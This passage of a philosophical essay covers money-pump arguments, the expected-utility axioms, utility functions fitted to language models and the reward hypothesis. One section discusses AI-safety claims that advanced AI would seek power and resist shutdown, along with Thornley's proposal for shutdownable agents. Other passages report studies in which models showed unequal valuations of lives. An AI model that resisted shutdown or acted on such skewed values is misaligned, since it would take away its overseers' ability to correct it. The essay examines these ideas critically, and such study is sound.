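A drawback of gaps is that they bring plausible principles into conflict. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes holds the egg and which the album, and the left box also contains a dollar. Francis and Gustafsson discuss two such principles in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. Stochastic Dominance requires her to prefer the left box, because it offers the same chances of the same prizes plus a dollar. Statewise Maximality permits her not to, because however the coin lands, she doesn't prefer the left box's contents to the right's. If a set of utility functions represents her preferences, she prefers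 the left box, since every function gives it the higher expected utility.

The owner of the egg is also vulnerable to a money pump. She might swap the egg and a dollar for the album, since she prefers neither, and then swap the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar for nothing. But her preferences don't force her to make both trades, and Thornley proposes a rule that prevents the loss, which is that she never chooses an option worse than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg and the dollar, she will not accept the egg alone. If her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers, the rule never requires her to choose against a preference.

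Gustafsson has a pump for completeness that does force the agent to pay, if she avoids needless risks of ending up with something worse. She holds the egg and knows that four offers will come, and accepting any of them ends the trading:

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

At offer 4 she might accept or refuse. Refusing offer 3 could therefore leave her with the album and $1 less, and could not lead to anything she prefers to the album, so she would accept it. At offer 2 she is choosing between the album and the egg less $2, and might choose either. Refusing offer 1 could therefore leave her with the egg less $2, and could not lead to anything she prefers to the egg less $1. So she accepts offer 1 and pays $1, although she could have kept the egg for free.

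Thornley's rule blocks this too. She would not pay $1 for the album after refusing it for free, and she would not pay $2 to keep the egg after refusing to pay $1. Gustafsson replies that breaking the rule would not be irrational, because at offer 4 the free album is no longer available and she doesn't prefer the egg to the album less $1. He may be right that rationality doesn't require the rule, but he doesn't show that following it is irrational, and an agent that follows it out of habit keeps its money.

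### Independence

The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known challenge to the independence axiom in 1953. It uses four lotteries, and each column below gives the prizes for one event.

| | 1% chance | 10% chance | 89% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| L₂ | $0 | $5M | $1M |
| L₃ | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| L₄ | $0 | $5M | $0 |

Many people prefer L₁ to L₂, because L₁ makes them rich for certain. They also prefer L₄ to L₃, because a 10% chance is nearly as good as an 11% chance and the prize is much bigger. No utility function fits both choices. With prizes in millions, preferring L₁ to L₂ means that

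u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1) + 0.01u(0), so 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

Preferring L₄ to L₃ means that

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0), so 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1).

These preferences contradict each other. L₁ and L₂ have the same prize in the last column of the table, and so do L₃ and L₄. Under independence, a shared prize should make no difference to the choice. Without the last column, the choice between L₁ and L₂ is identical to the choice between L₃ and L₄.

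Savage made the Allais choices himself when he first saw the problem. After putting the lotteries in a table like this one, he decided he had made a mistake and switched to L₃. Someone who still prefers L₄ after seeing the table needs a different reason to obey the axioms.

One answer is that the table leaves out disappointment. A person who gets nothing from L₂ knows that she gave up a certain million, whereas a person who gets nothing from L₄ would probably have got nothing anyway. If the disappointment is part of the outcome, the two zeros are different outcomes and the contradiction disappears. But if any difference in description can make a new outcome, any choices are compatible with the axioms. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. The dispute is then about whether it is reasonable to care about such disappointment.

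He also gives a money pump. Suppose a woman with the Allais preferences prefers $1M for certain to a 10/11 chance of $5M. She holds a ticket for L₄, which a dealer will settle in two draws. She has an 11% chance of reaching the second draw, which then gives her a 10/11 chance of $5M, so her overall chance of $5M is 10%. The dealer tells her that if she reaches the second draw, he will offer her $1M for her ticket. She knows she would accept, so her ticket now amounts to L₃. Since she prefers L₄, she pays the dealer a small fee to cancel the offer. But she could have had L₄ for free by turning down the $1M. If she instead prefers the 10/11 chance of $5M, a similar pump works when she starts with L₁, and Gustafsson has a more complicated one for people who prefer neither.

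The philosopher Lara Buchak defends the Allais choices in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). She argues that a rational agent can care about how its chances are spread between good and bad outcomes, as well as about their average. For a lottery with outcomes x₁, x₂ and x₃, from worst to best, her formula is

u(x₁) + r(p₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(p₃)[u(x₃) − u(x₂)],

where p₂ is the probability of getting at least x₂, and p₃ the probability of getting x₃. The agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r that expresses its attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility. A cautious agent might have r(p) = p², which gives less weight to improvements that are not certain. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for $0, $1M and $5M, this agent values the lotteries as follows:

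- L₁: 1
- L₂: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901
- L₃: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- L₄: 0.10² × 2 = 0.02

A cautious agent that follows Buchak's formula makes both Allais choices. It never prefers a lottery that gives worse chances at every level of prize, so its caution doesn't make it give up money for nothing in a single choice. But it can lose money over a series of choices, as the dealer's customer does. Some critics of money pumps, including Buchak, reply that such a loss need not be irrational, because at the start the agent can't make its later self refuse the swap. Gustafsson answers that the agent's own preferences prevent this. Such an agent would have to bind itself in advance, be resolute or accept an occasional loss.

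Daniel Ellsberg's paradox raises a similar problem for unknown probabilities. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet $100 on red than on black, which suggests they think red is more probable. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think black is more probable. In both cases they choose the bet with known chances, 30 in 90 and then 60 in 90. No single probability for black fits both choices, so these preferences violate Savage's theory. Gustafsson's more complicated pump also works against them.

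### Continuity

Suppose someone prefers two candy bars to one, and either to sudden death, but would not accept any risk of death for a second bar. She violates continuity, which requires that the risk of even a terrible outcome be worth taking for any gain if its probability is low enough.

This assumption gives grave harms a finite utility. Injury to the pedestrian had a utility of −99 because the robot's owner was indifferent at a 1% chance of it. If she had been indifferent at a one-in-a-million chance instead, the utility would have been −999,999. If she had refused any chance of injury, however small, no finite utility would have been low enough.

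The usual reply is that people often accept small risks of death, such as when they drive to a shop to buy candy. An owner who refused to accept any added risk of injury for punctuality would have to choose the safest route, even if the difference in risk was one in a trillion. Her preferences would be lexicographic, with punctuality mattering only when routes were equally safe.

Gustafsson adds an argument for continuity that he calls almost a money pump. If the owner would pay €5 to remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of an injury, and puts avoiding injury above everything else, she would also pay €5 to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance. An exploiter could take her money while giving up almost nothing. But she does get a slightly lower risk of injury in return, and he concedes that preferences can satisfy the other three axioms, violate continuity and never lead to a sure loss. If an injury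 is infinitely worse than a late parcel, paying the €5 is reasonable. Whether to accept continuity therefore depends partly on a judgement about what matters, which the threat of exploitation can't settle.

### Must advanced AI systems maximise expected utility?

Some writers on AI safety have used money pumps to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* gives the example of an agent that prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples, and so will pay to make a series of trades that leaves it with the fruit it started with. These writers claim that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility can end up giving away things it values for nothing. They argue that a sufficiently advanced system would not do this, so it will maximise expected utility. Many of them add that such a system would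 probably seek power and resist attempts to shut it down.

The argument for obeying the axioms often appeals to "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that only expected-utility maximisers avoid dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley checked the theorems cited for this claim and found that none of them proves it.

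| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern's, Savage's and Bolker and Jeffrey's theorems | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms have an expected-utility representation | Any link between breaking the axioms and losing something |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose beliefs break the laws of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | Any condition on preferences |
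| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms work like probabilities | Any condition on preferences |
| Complete class theorem | An undominated policy maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities | A reason for preferences to be complete and transitive, which the theorem assumes |

A critic replied in the comments with a short theorem showing that if an agent can state how much it would pay to move from any possible world to any other, and nobody can pump money from it, then its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that an agent can have no cycles and still not maximize expected utility. The critic agreed that an agent with a price for every move already has complete preferences. In the end they disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made a mistake or had just left out an assumption. The term "coherence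 theorem" still has no settled meaning. *Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026) applies it to the theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage only on a loose definition.

The more important question is whether exploitation gives an agent a reason to have complete preferences. Gustafsson's book is the most careful attempt to show that it does, and his arguments for transitivity, the standard form of independence and continuity all rely on completeness. The blog post *On Money-Pump Arguments* gives this dependence as a reason for finding the book unconvincing. Gustafsson's conclusion is also about what rationality requires, whereas a prediction about AI systems depends on what they will do. A system that follows Thornley's rule can avoid these losses without completing its preferences.

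Wentworth and Lorell argued that avoiding dominated strategies does imply maximising utility. They considered an agent that has several utility functions and refuses any trade that would lower one of them. This agent would refuse to swap the egg for the album, and so miss a later chance to swap the album for the egg and a dollar. Thornley replied that the fault is in the agent's rule for refusing trades, which ignores future offers, and not in its incomplete preferences.

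Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, then proved that an agent following a different rule never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, even under uncertainty. The agent looks ahead, considers the plans that are acceptable by its current preferences, and picks any of them that was not worse than another such plan available earlier. Petersen adapted the rule from Bradley (2015), who argues in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* that rationality requires neither completeness nor full transitivity. In his view, it is enough that no chain of preferences and indifferences leads from an option back to itself with a strict preference along the way.

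Critics worried that such an agent would gradually start to act as if its preferences were complete, because each option it turned down would limit its later choices. This matters to Thornley because his proposal for AI systems that let people shut them down relies on preferential gaps. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have picked the water. He proves that, for agents that face options they had not foreseen, the number of mutually incomparable options limits how far the gaps can close. A commenter on Petersen's post objected that this only moves the problem to the start, when the agent commits to a plan.

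Another reply is that a designer who can build an agent with gaps and a special rule could build an equally capable one with complete preferences and no such rule. Simpler designs are often easier to build, so this may be a reason to expect complete preferences in practice. But it is a claim about engineering, and a designer who wants the gaps for safety has a reason to accept the extra complexity.

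Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against critics such as Rohin Shah that coherence arguments give a reason to expect advanced AI to become more goal-directed, though she doesn't claim this is inevitable. The money pumps that don't rely on completeness support some pressure of this kind on agents with strict preference cycles, and on agents that prefer A to B but reverse that preference when both are mixed with the same lottery. The strength of this pressure depends on whether anyone offers the agent such trades and whether it can learn from its losses. An agent could remove both faults and still have a set of utility functions that rank many of its options differently.

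## Are preferences and utilities in the agent, or in our description of it?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms chooses as if it maximised the expected value of a function u. It doesn't show that anything inside the agent computes u, or that u explains what the agent does.

Suppose two delivery robots choose each day between a short cut and a detour. The first stores utilities of 1, 0.8 and 0 for a punctual, late and broken parcel, calculates the average utility of each route and takes the route with the higher average. The second stores no utilities. It takes the short cut if the chance of a punctual delivery is above 0.8, and otherwise takes the detour. The robots make the same choices between these routes, so the same utility function represents both. But if an engineer changes the first robot's 0.8 to 0.6, that robot will evaluate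 late parcels differently on every route, including routes it has not yet encountered. Changing the second robot's 0.8 would only change the threshold for choosing between these two routes.

### Realism and its rival

Realists about utility hold that utilities are states of the agent that help to cause its choices. The rival view is that utilities are only a convenient description of the agent's preferences. Realism is true of a robot that chooses by calculating utilities, but not of one that just follows rules. It is harder to tell whether realism is true of people and trained AI systems, because nobody wrote their programs line by line.

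The rival view fits the way many economists work. Dekel and Lipman argue that the goal of positive economic theory, which describes behaviour without recommending any, is to provide predictions and understanding. A utility function can help to predict what a shopper will buy even if nothing in her head corresponds to it, but it is less clear that it helps anyone understand her. If the function merely restates her preferences, then "she bought it because it maximised her utility" adds nothing to "she bought it because she preferred it".

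The order in which a mathematician defines things need not match the order in which they cause each other, so the theorem does not favour the rival view just because it starts from preferences and builds u out of them. Physicists built temperature scales from the expansion of mercury, even though heat causes the expansion. The theorem is also an "if and only if", so one can equally start with u and derive the preferences. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, starts closer to the utilities. He defends a version of the "naive" theory that takes probabilities and utilities as given, and he treats only preferences based on dominance as basic requirements of rationality.

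Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, argue that representation theorems can't tell us what utilities and degrees of belief are, or justify the rule of maximising expected utility. The probabilities that a theorem extracts from someone's preferences need not be her actual degrees of belief. Zynda (2000) supports this in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, pointing out that the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, if the agent combines them with utilities in a non-standard way.

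For example, suppose the calculating robot gives the cobblestones an 80% chance of being dry, and they are safe only when dry. A different program could store its confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, with 8.2 for dry and 2.8 for wet. These numbers add up to 11, so they aren't probabilities. To compare routes, the program subtracts 1 from each number, multiplies by the utility and adds up the results. The short cut scores 7.2 × 1 + 1.8 × 0 = 7.2, and the detour scores 7.2 × 0.8 + 1.8 × 0.8 = 7.2. Every score is nine times the expected utility, so the program makes the same choices as the original one.

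A realist can reply that this is one set of beliefs in two notations, like a temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Edward Elliott's draft *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* proposes an account of when two representations are equivalent and when they are different psychological models. He notes that without such an account it is unclear what even the usual probabilities mean. A realist can still use the theorems to measure beliefs and desires. *Ramsey’s Representation Theorem* separates the problem of measuring them from the problem of justifying claims about them, and criticises decision theorists for rarely doing so. Measuring utilities, as with the robot's owner, requires assuming that the agent maximises expected utility, and that assumption needs a separate justification.

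### When a utility function tells us nothing

Any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. We might reasonably explain this by giving apples a higher utility than oranges. But the purchases fit equally well with a degenerate function that gives a utility of 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases and, say, 0 to everything else. A stone maximises a function that gives 1 to lying still, and even the job candidate who pays the dean $60 to get her own contract back maximises a function that gives 1 to that series of trades.

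Her preferences are intransitive if the options are the three contracts. If the options are whole histories, her choices cannot form a cycle, because she lives through only one history. So the claim that an agent maximises utility has content only relative to a set of options that the agent can face more than once.

With a fixed set of options, the claim can be very strong. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs, and if there are no ties, an agent could answer the 45 comparisons in 2⁴⁵ ways, or about 35 trillion. Only about 3.6 million of these patterns, or one in ten million, fit a ranking. If the agent's answers do fit one, ten numbers can replace all 45 answers, and an observer who has seen some of the answers can often predict the rest. Writing down the degenerate function, by contrast, takes a full record of the behaviour, and the function predicts nothing until the agent has acted. Zhi-Xuan and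 colleagues make the related point that a bare list of comparisons between possible futures of the universe would take up enormous space and give little guidance in a new choice.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett took a middle position based on this kind of consideration. He held that an agent really has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it reveals a pattern in its behaviour that other descriptions would miss. The rule-following robot fails this test as long as it has only two routes, because its threshold describes its behaviour more briefly than a utility function would. A realist who cares about causes would ask for more, such as evidence that changing one internal quantity changes all the choices that depend on it.

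### What a choice reveals

Preferences, too, may be in our description rather than in the agent, although the rival view treats them as real and utility as a description of them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list three things that "preferring X to Y" can mean: a disposition to choose X, liking X more, or judging that X is better all things considered. Samuelson's proposal to define preferences by choices keeps only the disposition. This makes preferences easy to observe, but it rules out the possibility that an agent mistakenly chooses something it doesn't prefer.

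Suppose a guest at a hotel breakfast fills her cup from the flask of decaffeinated coffee. If she has read the label, her choice suggests that she prefers decaffeinated. If she thinks the flask holds ordinary coffee, the same choice suggests that she prefers ordinary coffee. An observer who knows only what she did can't tell these cases apart. Watching her on more mornings doesn't help if she makes the same mistake each time.

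If we defined her preference over flasks instead of drinks, her choice would reveal it whatever she believed, but that preference would disappear as soon as someone corrected the label, so it would be a poor guide to what she will do next. Knowing that she prefers ordinary coffee lets an observer predict that she will then switch flasks, but to infer that preference from her choice, the observer also has to attribute beliefs to her. This is one reason researchers who infer people's goals from their behaviour also need assumptions about what those people know and how they make mistakes.

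### Preferences that depend on the question

Even with beliefs held fixed, people can express different preferences depending on how someone asks. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic gave 173 students pairs of bets with nearly equal average payouts and had them choose one bet from each pair. In one pair, a safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while a long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Later the students saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. In every pair where they had chosen the safe bet, 127 students (73%) set a higher price for the long shot.

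These bets were hypothetical, and the economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that flaws in the experiments caused the effect. In 1979 they published a version designed to rule out the explanations an economist might offer, including a lack of real stakes, but the reversals persisted. Participants playing for real money priced the long shot higher in 70% of the cases where they chose the safe bet, but priced the safe bet higher in only 13% of the cases where they chose the long shot. Participants who received a flat fee priced the long shot higher in 56% of the cases where they chose the safe bet, so real stakes had not made people more consistent.

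The participants may have had intransitive preferences. For example, a person might prefer the safe bet to the long shot, but value the long shot at $5 and the safe bet at $4, and prefer $5 to $4, which makes a cycle. Or they may have had a stable ranking but been bad at naming prices. In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman distinguished between these explanations by also asking people to compare each bet with a fixed sum of money. Only about a tenth of the reversals came from intransitive choices. Most occurred because people priced the long shot higher than their own choices implied it was worth to them. This is probably because people start from the size of the prize when naming a price, but focus more on the chance of winning when choosing.

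Many psychologists concluded that people often construct a preference when they have to answer, instead of recalling one they already had. If so, there is no single ranking of the bets for a utility function to represent. There may be one ranking for choices and another for prices, and no fact about which is the person's own. The experiments don't show that all preferences are like this. The same participants would presumably choose $5 over $4 however an experimenter asked. The constructed answers aren't random either. The reversals run mostly in one direction, and an observer can predict them, but only by describing the question as well as the person.

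### Values and reasons behind preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people build their preferences from values and reasons, so a theory should start with those rather than with preferences. In their terms, preference is a "thin" concept, because it means only that one option is better than another. Concepts such as beauty, humour and health are "thick", because they also describe the thing they evaluate. If we know only that someone prefers one film to another, we can't tell what she would think of a third, but we might be able to if we also know that she found the first artistic and the second dull.

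They propose modeling a decision in three stages. First, the person evaluates the options by several standards, each with its own procedure. To judge whether an action is helpful, for example, she must work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action contributed to it. Next, she weighs the standards against each other, as far as she can. Finally, she acts on the resulting preferences, which may be incomplete. Their example is a person deciding whether to stay in a democratic country, where she faces a severe risk of poverty, or move to one with material security but no political freedom. She can judge each country by each standard and still be unable to rank them overall.

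A defender of utility theory can answer that none of this conflicts with the theorems, which apply to preferences of any origin. If someone's reasons lead her to a complete and consistent ranking, a utility function can represent it. Her values can appear in the function as features of each option, which it weights and adds. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that this proposal assumes a person can always trade her values off against each other, and that it doesn't explain why she makes the trade-offs she does. The first objection is stronger, because a single utility function can't represent preferential gaps. The second matters only to someone who wants the function to explain a person's preferences as well as represent them.

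A practical reply is that a model with several standards and a procedure for weighing them has more parts to estimate than a utility function, and many combinations of parts would produce the same choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that choices alone may reveal too little about a person's values, and suggest that language models could supply some of the missing knowledge about what evaluative words mean. They also allow that people often act from habit without going through the model's stages. The extra parts are justified if the model predicts new choices better than a utility function does, but their case for it is mainly conceptual.

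### Utilities fitted to language models

A language model will choose between any two outcomes a researcher describes, thousands of times if necessary, so researchers can test it for a utility function using more questions than any human volunteer would tolerate. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid striking the Earth. They showed pairs of outcomes to 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair in both orders and usually took ten answers to each prompt.

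The answers to a repeated question varied, so the researchers fitted a model with noise, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome x as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability that the language model picks x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the fraction equals 1 and the language model should pick x 84% of the time. The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, and 1,000 fitted numbers have to account for all of them. The researchers therefore tested the fit on comparisons that they had not used in the fitting.

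As the language models became more capable, the fit improved steadily and the utilities of lotteries came closer to the expected utilities of their outcomes. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a preference cycle. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Some of the fitted utilities were disturbing. Those for OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that about ten lives in the United States were worth one in Japan. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense".

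They also looked for utilities inside the models by training linear probes, simple formulas that predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity. In larger models, the probes did nearly as well as the freely fitted numbers. This shows that the activity contains information about the utilities, but not that the model uses it to choose. Another experiment comes closer to changing the calculating robot's stored 0.8. The researchers retrained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to give the answers of a simulated assembly of American citizens. Its agreement with the assembly on comparisons outside the training set rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. But training altered the whole network, so the result doesn't show that the model stores utilities in any particular place.

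The forced choice also builds in one of the axioms, because a model that must answer "A" or "B" can't express a preferential gap. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked "A" whichever option had that letter. It consistently picked the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret answers that depend on the order as indifference, though a gap would produce the same answers. They average over both orders, which turns these answers into a 50–50 split and makes the fitted utilities more accurate. Offering $3,001 would help to tell a gap from indifference, like the extra dollar with the Fabergé egg, but the three sums they report are too far apart for this.

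### Changing the order, wording and format

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, kept the same utilities when the presentation of the questions changed. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, reworded the request, replaced "A" and "B" with other labels, and placed the questions after long stretches of unrelated programming work. The utilities stayed highly correlated across all these versions.

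Other changes made far more difference. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the countries that Mazeika and colleagues had used. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no middle option, but chose "No preference" for every pair when a five-point scale included it. This weakens the claim that the forced choices uncovered a deeply held ranking. A person who must pick one of two identical tins will also show a pattern, perhaps always taking the one on the left. The result does not prove that GPT-4o values all lives equally, because developers train models to give that answer. It is also not an exact replication, since Khan and colleagues averaged ratings, whereas the original study computed rates of exchange from fitted curves.

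In another test, Khan and colleagues gave five leading models an opinion survey and changed only the order of the answer options (high to low or low to high) or the required reply format (a number or words). These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between the populations of different countries.

Models vary widely in how sensitive they are to the order of the options. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between a sooner and a later reward. Most gave almost the same answers when the labels changed from a/b to x/y, at least at the time horizons used as reference points. But when the options swapped places, some models made the same choice in fewer than 10% of cases. Averaging over both orders would make such a model look indifferent in nearly every case, although its answers may show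 only which position it favours.

Wording can also influence models in ways that resemble its effects on people. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt contained a cue about pleasure as when it contained one about practical use. Describing the purchase as a special treat had the largest effect, which is reasonable enough, since a treat is a different kind of purchase. It is harder to defend the 36% increase in the rate when the payment came from a gift card instead of a checking account, because the money is worth the same.

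In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of ranking 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in 24 models. They asked each model directly which of two values mattered more, and they inferred a second ranking from its decisions in 3,000 dilemmas. When models could also answer "equal" or "depends" to the direct questions, the two rankings agreed much better. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When those answers were allowed in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because so few decisive answers remained. Forcing a choice in the direct questions seems to mix real priorities with arbitrary ones, and forcing one in the dilemmas may create much of the ranking inferred from them.

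Despite these results, a model could still have a consistent ranking within each format. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this with seven open-weight models and four sets of 50 items. If a model has one ranking and the same amount of noise affects every item, its choices should satisfy a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. For example, if it picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. The models violated this condition by more than chance would explain, even with the wording and option order fixed.

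In one test, Chawla and colleagues asked models which of two people a runaway car should hit. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. The researchers suggest that a model draws on several rankings, each of them consistent, and that cycles like this one appear when an observer pools the answers. Votes on three candidates can also form a cycle when pooled, even if each voter's preferences are consistent. A mixture of rankings often predicted new answers better than a single ranking did, though the number of rankings needed varied. For Google's Gemma 4 31B, one was enough for the car dilemmas, but judging which jokes are funnier took about three.

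This evidence counts less against Mazeika and colleagues than it may seem to, because their noise model lets some outcomes have more variable utilities than others. Suppose outcomes A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 0.1, 0.1 and 8.9. The model then predicts that A beats B 99% of the time, B beats C 63% of the time and A beats C only 75% of the time. This violates strong stochastic transitivity even though the means form a single ranking. Their noise model can't produce a true cycle like the one with the athlete, in which each option wins most of its comparisons with the next.

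Such cycles may be rarer in the larger models that Mazeika and colleagues tested. They may also be rarer among outcomes as different as a kayak and an asteroid strike than among 50 jokes. Chawla and colleagues also found violations when they asked which of two cities has more people. That question has a correct answer, so this kind of inconsistency could come from different methods of guessing rather than from conflicting values.

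### From answers to behaviour

If a utility function describes what a model wants, and not only how it answers comparisons, it should help predict what the model does elsewhere. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, found some support for this. They asked five models to rate their motivation for various tasks from 0 to 100. In separate sessions, the models chose one of two tasks and carried it out, and they tended to choose the task they had rated higher. The ratings also correlated with the quality of the work (0.33 to 0.41). But a model might give higher ratings to tasks it is good at, and then the correlation would be weak evidence of motivation. A one-sentence prefix could also change both the ratings and the choices. For example, telling a model that its effort would make no difference lowered its rating and made it avoid the task.

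Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran a more direct test. They fitted utilities to the forced choices of seven models, using the same noise model as Mazeika and colleagues. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked each model to enter a competition by writing essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. If the model won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the pairs of texts without knowing which outcome went with which. The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), no better than chance.

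The result shows that the fitted utilities fail to predict behaviour that one might expect them to influence. It doesn't show that the models lack preferences, because a human translator may also work equally well whichever charity receives her fee. A sentence urging the models to make an effort improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so they had room to do better. The sponsor's plans did have some effect. When winning would fund something harmful, the models' texts won only 40.5% of comparisons with texts written for a competition that had no sponsor.

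## How is a reward function built from preferences?

A reward function assigns a number to each step of a history, and these numbers have to add up to the utility of the whole history. In 2004, Richard Sutton proposed that this is always possible. His reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a number that the agent receives. The computer scientist John McCarthy described intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If both are right, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build an intelligent machine.

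Researchers disagree about the reward hypothesis. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, list it among the field's dogmas, and Skalse and Abate, in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, argue against it. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly which preferences it holds for.

### What the hypothesis claims

Whether the hypothesis is true depends on what counts as a goal. If a goal is just a fixed action for each state, the hypothesis is true because, as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out, a reward of +1 for the prescribed action and −1 for any other will always express that goal. But then the agent only has to carry out what someone has already worked out, and Bowling and colleagues think this leaves too little for intelligence to do.

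They define a goal as a preference relation over lotteries of finite histories. This relation does not depend on the environment. The owner prefers punctual runs whatever the streets are like, but the streets limit which lotteries the robot can produce.

Bowling and colleagues compare policies over longer and longer runs. In a given environment, each policy produces, for each length, a lottery over histories of that length. Policy π₁ is at least as good as π₂ if, from some length onwards, π₁'s lottery is always at least as good as π₂'s. They compare expected total rewards in the same way. Suppose one policy earns 11 on the first step and 1 on every later step, a second policy earns 2 on every step, and there is no discounting. The first policy's total is higher until the tenth step, when the totals are equal, and the second policy's total is higher at every step after that, so the second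 policy is better.

Abel and Ho (2026) note in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that this is one of several natural ways to compare policies. It leaves some policies unranked. If one policy's total alternates forever between 1 and 0 and another's stays at 0.5, neither stays ahead permanently, even though the owner can compare their histories at any given length.

On this reading, the hypothesis is that every goal has a reward function and a discount that together rank policies in the same order as the goal does. The discount can vary from step to step, so one formula covers tasks that end, tasks that continue forever with discounting, and tasks where only the average reward matters.

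### A reward for any utility function

Suppose the robot's runs contain two kinds of step, delivering a parcel (a) and collecting an empty crate (b). The history ab is a delivery followed by a collection. The empty history, ε, is a run with no steps, and we give it a utility of 0.

We can find the other utilities from the owner's preferences over lotteries, as before. Let u(b) = 1. If she is indifferent between b for certain and an even chance of a or ε, then u(a) = 2. If she is also indifferent between a for certain and a lottery that gives ab with probability 0.8 and ε otherwise, then u(ab) = 2.5.

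Any such utility function yields a reward at once. The reward for a step t after a history h is the amount by which the step changes the utility:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h),

where h·t is the history h with t added at the end. Here t stands for a step, which is an observation and the action that follows it, and no longer for a time. Collecting a crate earns 1 at the start of a run but only 0.5 after a delivery. The rewards for the run ab are 2 and 0.5, which add up to u(ab). The same happens for every history, because the utilities of the intermediate stages cancel out.

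The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are enough to make the hypothesis true, but in a way that Bowling and colleagues call trivial, because the reward for a step can depend on everything that came before it. With two kinds of step, there are 2,046 different histories of one to ten steps, and each could need its own reward. Computing the reward may take a complete memory of the run, which both the robot and someone watching it may lack. The hypothesis is more useful if it guarantees a Markov reward, r(t), which depends only on the latest step, but that requires a fifth axiom.

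### The fifth axiom

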